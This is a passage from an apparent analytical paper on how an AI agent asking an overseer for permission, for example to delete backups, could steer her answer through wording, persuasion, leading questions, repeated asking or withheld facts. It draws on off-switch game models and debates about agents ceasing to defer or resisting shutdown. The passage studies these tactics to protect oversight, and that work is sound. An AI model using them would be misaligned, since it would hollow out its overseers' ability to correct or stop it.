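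An agent could forecast the average perfectly and still be unable to predict Dana's answer. Suppose it correctly predicts that 64% of office managers say yes to "out-of-date backups" and 35% say yes to "only copies". If nobody moves against the trend, 35% would agree to either wording, 36% would refuse both, and 29% would agree only to "out-of-date backups". An agent trying to delete the files should mention "out-of-date backups", but 36% of managers will still refuse, and it can't tell whether Dana is one of them. How much an answer obtained this way is still worth depends on how far the wording has shifted the odds.

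Predicting how a group's answers will divide doesn't solve this either. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies it had never seen, its predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 26% better than the original model's. But a forecast that 60% of people will say yes can be exactly right without identifying which people will. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes models that stand in for survey respondents as sometimes close to human behaviour but unreliable. A model may also give realistic answers to each wording but get wrong how much the answers differ between wordings, which is the warning in the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment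 effects* (2026).

Some researchers do model individuals. Vivalt mentions work by Chetty and colleagues (2026), who used "digital twins" to predict how people in workforce training would have fared without it. This is closer to what the argument requires, but it predicts how someone fares without an intervention, while an agent trying to steer Dana must predict how her answer would change with the question.

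The effect of wording on one person's answer is hard to measure even in principle, because Dana can answer only one version first. If the agent then asks her the other version, she will remember what she just said, and the experiment with the foreign reporters shows that an earlier question can change the answer to a later one. None of the forecasting studies described here compared a model's prediction with one known person's response to a change of wording, so they do not settle premise 2 in the form the argument needs.

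An agent that works with the same overseer for a long time could partly learn how wording affects that person's answers. If it asks Dana for permission several times a day and varies the phrasing, after a year it will have hundreds of her answers. It could estimate how she usually reacts to the word "permanently", or to a request that arrives late on a Friday. Each estimate would still be an average, taken over Dana's past answers instead of over other people. It would probably be least reliable for a decision unlike any of the earlier ones, which is often where designers most want a human answer.

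### When the AI argues its case

An agent can also offer reasons, answer objections and keep the conversation going. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested how well current models do this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The first three experiments concerned UK policy. Participants rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI persuader, without being told which, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

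The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional charity canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters came back and spent about eight hours practising against the AI and reading what it would have written in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

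These are points on an agreement scale, so they don't give the share of people who changed sides. Hackenburg and colleagues report that, of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Some would presumably have changed sides anyway, so the whole 48% can't be attributed to the AI. The other 52% still didn't support the proposal, even though the AI had been more persuasive than world champions.

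Persuading someone with arguments differs from rewording a question because an argument can give them new information. If the agent gives Dana a good reason to delete the backups, she learns something new, and her answer may be better for it. She learns nothing new if the agent only changes "forbid" to "allow" in its question. These persuasion results therefore can't be added to the wording effects, and they don't show that an AI could get the same influence from a single well-chosen sentence.

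But the distinction is less reassuring given how the AI persuaded people. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. If Dana can't tell good reasons from bad ones, her answer depends on which reasons the agent chooses to give her, and the exchange begins to fail the dependence test.

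Limiting the length of the conversation would help a little. Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems write messages of about 55 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending them, as the debaters had done. These systems did as well as the coached debaters. The researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Permission requests are usually a few sentences long, so an agent making one would lose the advantage of saying more, but it might still argue as well as a coached champion debater.

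In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Most of the difference came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 points higher with the AI. So people acted on what they had heard, but they had at most £1 at stake.

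The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. That is a serious limit for elections, but it matters much less for an irreversible deletion, because the agent needs Dana to agree only until it has deleted the files.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with bad aims might use persuasion on the people who audit it. But their participants had volunteered to chat with strangers about public policy and bore no responsibility for what happened next. An overseer, by contrast, knows she is making a decision, often knows the subject, and can check a claim before replying.

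### Leading questions from a chatbot

A question can also assume a false claim without arguing for it. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues showed 200 people a silent film of an armed robbery and then questioned most of them about it. Five of the 25 questions were misleading. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

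Some participants answered questions on an ordinary form, some answered a scripted chatbot, and some talked to a language-model chatbot. A control group skipped the questioning. Everyone then answered follow-up questions that tested whether they remembered the false details.

| How people answered the misleading questions | False memories immediately | False memories after a week |
|---|---|---|
| no questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
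| ordinary form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages show how many of the five details people misremembered, on average. The misleading questions alone added about 11 percentage points on the form and 16 with the scripted chatbot, a difference that was not statistically significant. So there is no good evidence that a question misleads people more because a chatbot asks it.

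The language-model chatbot added nearly 26 points, but Chan and colleagues had instructed it to agree with participants and reinforce their answers. When someone accepted the false detail about the car, the chatbot told them they were right and elaborated on the robbers' vehicle. The extra false memories therefore can't be attributed to wording alone, though it is plausible that a chatbot would praise people for their answers.

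False memories from the language-model chatbot did not decline over the week, but the control group made more mistakes, so the gap between the two groups narrowed from about 26 points to 16.

Leading questions can change what a person remembers, a danger the disease problem doesn't pose. A student who gambles after reading about deaths still has the same facts, and might choose differently if someone described them another way. A witness who now remembers a car the chatbot suggested has lost some of the information that made her worth asking. If a colleague later asks her a neutral question, her answer may still include what the chatbot supplied.

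### Overseers unlike the volunteers

Most people in these experiments had no special knowledge, answered once and didn't know that anyone had chosen the wording to influence them. An overseer may differ in each respect.

Expertise should help people resist being swayed by wording, most obviously when the answer is a number. A misleading hint should have little effect on someone who knows the height of Everest, and Klein and colleagues suggest that such knowledge may explain why the hints worked better in some samples than in others. The evidence on persuasion is less encouraging. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew relatively much. These figures compare two kinds of persuader, so they don't show how much less the knowledgeable people moved overall. Those people were also members of the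 public who had read up on an issue, and a database engineer asked about her own database might resist much better.

Paying attention may protect people less than one would hope. The disease effect was about as large in supervised laboratories as it was online, and Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who failed a check on whether they were engaging with the conversation, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results. But a busy overseer who approves dozens of requests in a morning may well pay less attention than someone paid to take part in a single conversation.

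The overseer can also learn from repeated questions. Tversky and Kahneman's students each saw only one version of the problem, but Dana might see "out-of-date backups" in March and "only copies" in June, and ask why the agent described the same kind of file in two ways. She can do this only if she sees both descriptions and remembers them. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a subject for future research, because nobody knows whether the effects would wear off or build up.

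An overseer who knows that the wording was chosen to get a particular answer might discount it. The available evidence is about a weaker disclosure, that a message was AI-generated. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which this label did not make messages less persuasive, but a reader can't learn from it which answer the writer wants. If the agent began its request to Dana by saying it would prefer to delete the backups, she would know which answer its wording was likely to favor, and could ask it for the best case for keeping them before she replied.

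## The robot that waits for permission: what a partly steered answer is still worth

Rewording a question usually doesn't change most people's answers, so an agent that words its question to get a "yes" will often only partly determine the answer it receives. The bounded influence reply is that such an answer still carries information. The off-switch game lets us quantify that information and see what sort of agent would give some of it up.

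### A robot with three moves

In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot is considering a single act that is worth U to a human, where U may be positive or negative. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it and aims to do what is best for the human. The robot can act without permission, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the act and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch the robot off.

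Let p(U) be the chance that the human allows an act of value U. Waiting is worth E[p(U)U], averaged over the robot's beliefs about U. A robot that doesn't wait will act if it expects the act to be good and switch itself off if it doesn't, so it gets whichever is larger of E[U] and 0. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[p(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The value of asking is the expected gain from asking and following the answer over the best the robot could do without asking.

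A rational human allows the acts that are good for her and stops the rest. A robot that waits for her decision therefore gets every gain and avoids every loss, so waiting is never worse than always acting or never acting. Waiting is strictly better as long as the robot gives some probability to the act being good and some to its being bad, so even a robot that is 99% sure the act is good should wait. If she stops it, the act must have been bad, and the robot is better off for having been stopped.

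Now suppose the human approves a fixed share p of proposals, whatever U is. Waiting is then worth p × E[U], which lies between 0 and E[U], so it never beats the better of acting and switching off. Under full steering, the robot can word its proposal so that the human always says yes, so p is 1 and waiting is worth exactly as much as acting without permission.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

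Δ = σ² E[p′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where p′(U) is how steeply the chance of permission rises with the value of the act, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The robot has a reason to wait if it is unsure and the human can tell good acts from bad ones. It has a reason not to wait if it already leans strongly one way and expects her to overrule it. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not show the child a big red off switch.

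In this model the human's mistakes are noise, and the robot can't influence them because it has only one way to propose the act. An agent that can choose its wording has many ways, each with its own p(U). A slanted question typically makes p(U) flatter, which lowers the value of asking, but it also makes the human overrule the robot less often, which raises that value. Which effect is larger depends on the robot's confidence.

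### Three ways to ask about the backups

The numbers in this example are invented. Deleting the backups is worth +10 to the firm if nobody needs the files and −10 if somebody does. Only Dana knows whether anybody needs them, and she sometimes answers wrongly because she is busy or misremembers. The agent can ask her a neutral question, one that partly steers her answer, or one that fully steers it.

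| Question | "Yes" if deletion is good | "Yes" if deletion is bad | Value of asking at even odds | Information in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | 90% | 10% | 4 | 0.53 bits |
| leaning | 98% | 40% | 2.9 | 0.34 bits |
| fully steering | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 bits |

At even odds, deleting without asking is worth 0 on average, so all the value comes from asking. With the leaning question, the firm gains 10 in 98% of the good cases and loses 10 in 40% of the bad ones. Good and bad cases are equally likely, so the average value is 4.9 − 2 = 2.9. The last column measures how much the answer reduces the agent's uncertainty, where 1 bit would remove it entirely.

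The leaning question raises approval of bad deletions by 30 points, about the largest swing consistent with the big replication's results on the disease problem. Yet it keeps nearly three quarters of the neutral question's value, which is good evidence for the bounded influence reply. But a "no" to it is much more reliable than a "yes". After a "yes", the deletion is 71% likely to be good, compared with 90% after a neutral "yes". After a "no", it is only 3% likely to be good, because Dana refused in spite of the push. Anyone who later finds an approval in the log should know which question produced it.

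Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that this kind of calculation covers every version of the game. They allow any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and prove that five numbers decide what the robot should do: the chance that the act is good, its average gain if good, its average loss if bad, and the chances r₊ and r₋ that the human decides correctly in the good and bad cases. Waiting is worth

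P(good) × r₊ × gain − P(bad) × (1 − r₋) × loss

This is the formula in their proof. (The printed theorem mistakenly has r₋ where the proof has 1 − r₋.) In the neutral question, r₊ and r₋ are both 90%, while in the leaning one they are 98% and 60%. Wording affects only these two terms in the formula, so a designer could estimate how slanted a prompt is from past approvals and refusals, provided someone later found out which of the acts were good.

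The model needs separate error rates for good and bad acts. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game further, to one probability that the act is preferable and one that the human is rational. With only one probability for rationality, the model can't distinguish a careless overseer from one who was pushed towards "yes" by the wording.

### How a well-meaning agent comes to lean

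Suppose the agent wants only what is best for the firm and is 95% sure that nobody needs the files. It values deleting them without asking at 9.0. It values asking the neutral question at 8.5, because Dana would block one good deletion in ten and the agent thinks that nearly all deletions like this are good. It values asking the leaning question at 9.11. So even without any ill will, the agent would rather ask the leaning question than delete the files without asking, and it would rather do either than ask the neutral question.

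The effect of a "no" on the agent depends on how it asked. After a neutral question, a "no" would lower its confidence from 95% to 68%. It would still think the deletion was probably right, so obeying Dana would look like a mistake. After a leaning question, a "no" would lower its confidence to 39%, and it would agree with her that the files should stay. The agent would therefore agree with either answer to the leaning question, which removes the disagreement that makes deference matter most.

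The more confident the agent is, the more it slants its question. With these three questions, an agent that is less than about 79% sure does best to ask the neutral one. Between 79% and 97%, it prefers the leaning question. Above 97%, it prefers either the question that always gets a "yes" or no question at all, which are worth the same to it. A rule that the agent must ask before every irreversible action would therefore make the most confident agents ask, but they would choose the question that always gets a "yes", which makes Dana's answer worthless.

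Whether the tilt does harm depends on whether the agent's confidence is justified. If 95% of such deletions really are good, the firm does better with the tilted question, because it corrects for Dana's habit of refusing some good ones. If only half are good, the tilt cuts the value of asking from 4 to 2.9. The firm is worse off with the tilt when fewer than 79% of the deletions are good. So the more overconfident an agent is, the more it weakens the check on its overconfidence.

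Banning the leaning question helps only if the agent also has to ask. Otherwise the ban could backfire, because an agent that is between 90% and 97% sure would rather delete the files without asking than ask neutrally. At even odds, deleting without asking is worth nothing, while a leaning question is still worth 2.9.

The dependence test measures how far deference has collapsed. Suppose an agent that is 95% sure the deletion is bad asks the mirror image of the leaning question, which gets a "yes" in 60% of good cases and 2% of bad ones. Dana's information then changes the chance of a "yes" by 58 percentage points, whichever agent is asking. The agent's view changes it by 38 points, from 98% to 60% in good cases and from 40% to 2% in bad ones. With the neutral question these figures are 80 and 0, and with full steering they are 0 and 100. Deference can therefore collapse by degrees, and a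 confident agent's deference can collapse substantially while every exchange still looks like a request for permission.

Checking that the off switch works wouldn't reveal any of this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) counts a switch as functional if the agent ends up off whenever it waits and the human replies "off". This requirement is sensible, but an agent that asks leaning questions can satisfy it completely, because it does stop whenever Dana says no.

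Designers could try to reduce the tilt by making agents less sure of themselves. In the simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, however, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. In the backup example, an agent whose 95% confidence is justified loses 0.61 each time it acts as if it were unsure and asks neutrally.

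There is a better case for making sure that an agent represents its actual uncertainty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let a human send the robot a set of her past choices, from which the robot estimates her tastes before deciding whether to defer. They ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred to a human who made mistakes. It had no doubts about its estimate, so it didn't defer whether or not the estimate was right. Robots that also tracked how uncertain the estimate was sometimes deferred, even when they tracked it only roughly.

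Benavoli and colleagues also found that if communication lowers the payoff at all, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. Communication with Dana usually lowers it, because Dana's time costs the firm something. But in their game the human supplies the information and the robot doesn't choose any wording, so their result covers when a robot will ask but not how it would phrase the question.

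### What happens when the agent can ask again

The bounded influence reply holds up well for the single answer considered so far, but a limit on how much one question can influence Dana doesn't limit what an agent can do with several questions.

The simplest way around the limit is to keep asking until she says yes. If her answers are independent of each other, an agent that asks the neutral question up to five times, stopping at the first "yes", will get permission for 41% of bad deletions. That is about the same as with one leaning question. With up to five leaning questions, it would get permission for 92%, and the value of asking at even odds would fall to about 0.4.

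Asking repeatedly does harm if the agent throws away the answers it dislikes, but it can help if the agent combines them, because each answer contains some information. If the agent asks neutrally three times and follows the majority, the value of asking rises from 4 to 4.7. Even three leaning questions are worth about 4.4, more than a single neutral one, if the agent deletes the files only when all three answers are "yes". So a designer who wants to rely on bounded influence has to control how the agent counts refusals as well as how it words its requests.

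A well-meaning agent can discard refusals too. If the agent that is 95% sure asks Dana its leaning question and she says no, its confidence falls to 39%. It now prefers the neutral question, and it estimates that asking her again is worth 2.9, while giving up is worth 0. But if the true odds are even, asking again after a "no" and never after a "yes" lowers the value of the whole exchange from 2.9 to 2.7, even though it looks like conscientious double-checking.

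Real overseers are affected by having been asked before. Dana may keep refusing because she refused once, or give in because she is tired of the question. Benavoli and colleagues leave the repeated version of their game to future work, so these figures show what could happen rather than what people would do.

Choosing among many framings is a different problem, because the agent needs to ask only once. Suppose it has ten wordings, each of which would get a "yes" from 40% of overseers when the deletion is bad, and whether one works on Dana is unrelated to whether another does. The chance that at least one would work on her is then 99.4%. An agent that knew which one would work could get a "yes" almost every time.

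This requires the agent to predict how Dana in particular reacts. An agent that knows only the averages would be back at 40%. The independence assumption also favors the agent, since people who resist one slanted question probably tend to resist others. Still, the bounded influence reply depends heavily on the agent not knowing much about the individual overseer. As the agent learns more about that person, the strong reading of premise 1, on which some framing gets any answer from anyone, comes closer to being true.

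### When the agent has learned enough to stop asking

An agent may also stop needing the answer, because earlier answers have already taught it what the human wants.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a model in which a human gives a robot an order at every step. She knows what she wants but doesn't always order the best action. The robot works out her preferences from her orders and may ignore an order. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot acting on its best estimate of her preferences does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys, and that always obeying is best only if the human never makes mistakes. In their simulations, the robot grew less obedient as it learned, until it followed her orders only when they were the best ones.

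By the dependence test, that robot has not simply replaced her judgment with its own. If her values had been different, her earlier orders would have been different and so would the robot's behaviour. But the robot now follows her latest order only when it matches what the robot was already going to do. The arrangement works because the simulated human's preferences stay fixed and the robot's model of her is correct. Milli and colleagues also tested incorrect models. A robot whose model omits something the human cares about is less obedient than it should be, while one whose model includes irrelevant concerns is more obedient. They recommend giving robots models that are too complex rather than too simple, so that the robots err towards obeying.

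An agent that slants its questions can make its own model wrong. Suppose it starts out believing the deletion is 50% likely to be good, asks the leaning question, gets a "yes", and forgets that the wording was slanted. It will then put the probability at 90%, when the right figure is 71%. At 71% it would have asked its next question about those files neutrally, but at 90% it slants that question too, and another "yes" makes it even more confident.

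Arbital's entry on *updated deference* turns the point about learning into a general objection to making AI safe through uncertainty. Under that plan, the AI is unsure of its goal and believes that humans know more about the goal than it does. If they try to switch it off, it should let them, because by its own uncertain standards they will probably do better without it. The objection is that the AI would do even better to keep running, learn everything the humans can teach it about the goal, and then pursue the goal itself. After that it has no reason to defer, and if it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

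The entry considers several repairs. The designers could make the AI believe that it can't learn the goal by watching people. But it defers only because it thinks that what people do is connected with the right goal, and it could learn from any such connection. They could make it believe that human behaviour is good but compatible with several goals. Then it could probably find something that serves all of those goals even better than the humans would. Or they could give it doubts that no evidence could settle. It would then average over the possibilities and behave just like an AI with a fixed goal. According to the entry, designers need an AI that expects its own reasoning to go wrong even after it has taken all the evidence into account, and nobody knew how to specify one.

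Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) put the objection to Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. It printed his answers alongside replies from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose research institute had raised the objection. The post's example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. As long as it doesn't know the colour, it may have a reason to let people switch it off, since they would at least get the colour right. So it asks them, and once they have said "red" it no longer needs them.

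Russell answered that "keep observing" is itself an act, so the off-switch game applies to it too. Unless the AI is already certain what the human will decide, it does best to announce that it plans to keep observing and to let her stop it. He saw no problem if continued observation is guaranteed to be harmless, and if it isn't, the AI has a reason to ask. He also thought the paperclip example was contrived, because an AI could become certain of such a goal only if its designers had assigned zero probability to everything else people might want. If they had ruled out the true goal but left in one that was 0.1% different, humans would still get 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve without the AI.

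Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops asking once it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of looking, even if it is still uncertain. It then acts on an average over the possibilities that remain. He expected that, for any learning rule people currently know how to write, this average would be disastrously far from human values. If somebody did find the right rule, the AI would be safe because it had the right goal, but it still wouldn't let anyone correct it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. Yudkowsky's argument holds if it could, and Russell's holds if it couldn't.

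Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether the value of asking can keep an agent deferring indefinitely. The backup agent no longer has an incentive to ask neutrally when it is only 90% certain, because it knows Dana makes mistakes. Russell's argument that the AI will always announce its plans holds only if the human's decisions are good enough to be worth waiting for. But he is right that an agent with a nearly correct model does little damage when it stops asking. The incentive to defer therefore protects the overseer well while the agent is unsure, but gives little protection if the agent is confident and wrong.

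*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives an example of confident error in which a programming mistake leaves the robot with the wrong goal 5% of the time. In those cases the robot ignores the human's instruction to shut down and causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The game can otherwise yield at most 2, so the human would have done better never to switch the robot on. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning, and that even one that does might fail to learn what people actually prefer.

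*The Off-Switch Game* points out that the human in its model is the robot's only source of information about U. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of another source as a third condition for deference, after calibrated uncertainty and a human whose interventions carry information. The server agent would face a mild form of this problem if it could read Dana's email. It might find the message about the tax audit and keep the files without asking her, or find nothing and conclude that it no longer needed to ask.

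### When the human and the robot know different things

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and lets each side see things the other can't. The human and the AI still want the same outcome, and the human is still perfectly rational, but the AI sometimes does best by not asking.

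Their main example happens to be about deleting files. A user runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has some code for deleting the files, which works with only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these results:

| | Old code | New code |
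|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user doesn't know which code it has, so she says no if she has version 1.0 and yes if she has version 2.0, for an average result of +1. The best plan is for the assistant to run old code without asking and ask only about new code, which raises the average to +7/4. When the assistant asks under this plan, the user can infer that the code is new and would crash version 1.0.

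Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can learn nothing from its observations that the human can't learn from theirs, it can always defer without loss. If the human knows nothing relevant that the AI doesn't, the AI never needs to defer. The results are less intuitive between these extremes, where giving the human more information or giving the AI less can make the AI ask less often. In a variation with three versions of the operating system, letting the user see the full version number instead of just the first digit raises the average result from 1 to 4/3 but makes the assistant ask less often.

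If the AI can tell the user everything it has seen, always deferring is again among the best plans. In the main example a single word would be enough, because a user who knew whether the code was old or new would choose correctly every time and get an average of 2. Letting the AI share only part of what it has seen helps less reliably. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one more possible message changes the AI from always asking to hardly ever asking. Most approval prompts give the user only part of the information, since they show a few lines about an action that may rest on thousands of lines of code.

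They also consider a human who decides only from what she sees and infers nothing from being asked by the AI. More information can leave her worse off, because it may change her mind in just those cases where her old answer was the better one given what the AI knew. If the AI could choose what to show her, it might therefore show her less, even though its goals are exactly the same as hers. Dana's agent would be doing this if it left out that the backups were the only copies because it expected the fact to alarm her into a mistake.

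## The sealed envelope: answers the agent cannot shape

Dana knows only what her agent tells her, so the agent can affect her decision by leaving out a fact. According to the independent information reply, overseers usually also know and value things that the agent can neither predict nor shape. But predicting an answer and shaping it are different abilities, and a thought experiment about an envelope shows which one matters for collapse.

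### Three envelopes

Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling a new agent to maximise whatever reward function it finds described in an envelope. They consider three versions of the instruction:

1. Maximise the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
2. Maximise the reward that someone will write in it an hour from now.
3. Maximise the reward that someone would have written in it an hour from now if nobody had switched you on.

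The agent can shape the answer only under the second instruction. It can write the message itself or persuade whoever is writing it, and whatever ends up on the paper becomes its goal. Under the first instruction, it can burn the paper or forge a new one, but neither changes what the paper said an hour ago. The third instruction, like the second, is about the future, but a future without the agent. The agent could still put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from that message about what would otherwise have been there.

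The answers in the first and third envelopes don't have to be unpredictable to pass the dependence test. Even if the agent is certain that Dana wrote "keep last year's files", her answer passes because the agent can't shape it. Unpredictability affects only the value of asking.

The first and third instructions are uninfluenceable. Formally, a learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment, and the agent's credence in a reward function *R* after any complete history *h* is

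P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

Here μ is an environment, including how people would answer each question, and ξ is the agent's initial beliefs. The agent's actions affect only the second factor. They can help the agent learn which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function goes with that environment.

### The coin flip the agent can invert

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. But Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an agent can manipulate an unriggable process, even though the agent can't change the goal it expects to end up with.

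A coin flip decides which side the agent plays. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets a reward of 1 if white doesn't win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the pieces. If it swaps them and the coin lands heads, it plays white and gets its reward if white doesn't win.

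The agent has a 50% chance of ending up with the "white wins" reward whether or not it makes the swap, because that reward follows heads without the swap and tails with it. The process is therefore unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because it is much easier to lose a game of chess on purpose than to win one.

An agent would do the same thing to Dana if it arranged in advance to treat her "yes" as a "no" and vice versa. If she is equally likely to give either answer, the goal the agent expects to end up with stays the same, but she gets the opposite of what she asked for. The first check in the dependence test wouldn't reveal this, because the outcome depends on her answer, but the second would, because an agent that found winning easier than losing would have left the rewards alone.

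Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has a matching uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour. However, the matching process can involve very strange goals. In the example of the child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, if the parents' answers are independent and both would say "banker", the child's correct goal under the matching process is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. The chess agent would also behave the same way under its matching process, so it would still make the swap. An uninfluenceable process therefore guarantees that facts outside the agent's control determine the goal, but these may not be the facts the designers had in mind.

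### Acting on what people would have said

The third envelope suggests a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy π, which is a fixed way of behaving, and define the correct goal in each environment by

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

where ρ is the original learning process. In words, the agent works out what would have happened if it had followed the default, and which goal the original process would have given it. That goal is correct whatever the agent actually does. If the child's default is to ask its mother, the right career is the one she would name, even if the child never speaks to her.

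Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a four-by-three grid. The agent starts with its father one square to the west, its mother two squares to the east, money one square north and a stethoscope one square south. The money is worth 10 to a banker and the stethoscope 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The standard agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it reaches, and stays evenly split between the two goals if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent uses the construction above, with walking east to the mother as its default. The researchers trained both agents by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each move in each situation, and ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

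| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Score by its own reckoning | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| any combination, all equally likely | asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
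| both the same, either answer equally likely | asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent knows what its mother will say but can't count itself a banker until she says it, so it loses 0.4 on a pointless walk. In the second, it avoids both parents, because hearing "doctor" would make the money worthless to it. In the third, it asks its father because he is nearer. Half the time he disagrees with the mother, and the agent then makes three penalized moves, collects the wrong object and gets a true score of −0.3.

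The true scores depend on the researchers' choice to treat the counterfactual process as correct, which made the mother's answer right by definition. If they had made asking the father the default, the standard agent's 5.2 in the third case would also have been its true score. The experiments show how riggable agents misbehave, but they don't help a designer decide whose answer should count.

The construction also doesn't make the agent ask. In the first two cases, the counterfactual agent goes straight to the correct object without visiting either parent, because it already knows what its mother would say.

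*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares the counterfactual approach with treating answers as evidence about a fixed goal, as CIRL does. Both make learning uninfluenceable. The evidence approach depends on a model of people that designers have to supply, since the agent never observes the true goal and can't check the model against it. The counterfactual approach requires only a prediction of what people would have said, which the agent can learn to make if people respond in a stable way. Under either approach, the agent may still want more information than people wish to give, and the paper gives the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

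### Ways to keep an answer independent

Nobody can observe what Dana would have written in a world without the agent, but designers can get closer to the first envelope. Courts, hospitals and survey researchers have used several methods that might help, though none of the studies below involved an agent asking for permission.

The simplest way to get an answer the agent cannot shape is to record the overseer's view before the agent says anything. This blocks premise 1, that the answer depends on the framing, because the agent's wording can't affect a view that is already recorded. Dana might write in January, "Keep anything the tax office could ask for, and delete spare copies after a month."

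*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on how the timing of AI advice affects human judgment. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged how likely three defendants were to be guilty, with help from a fictitious AI system. The AI's assessment matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Some people saw the assessment before giving their own judgment, and others saw it afterwards. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments reduced accuracy most when people saw them before judging.

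Working systems often use the worse order, in which people see the system's assessment before making their own. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

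An agent could still influence how people apply a recorded view. Dana's note says what to do with spare copies, but the agent may decide which files count as spare copies. If it also chooses when to ask for her views, it can ask before she hears about the audit.

A second safeguard is to consult someone who hasn't heard from the agent. This also blocks premise 1, because that person's answer doesn't depend on how the agent framed the question, though it may depend on how someone else did. Breast cancer screening offers a large natural test, because two specialists usually read each mammogram. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1,119,191 women in England. At some centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, and at others the software hid it.

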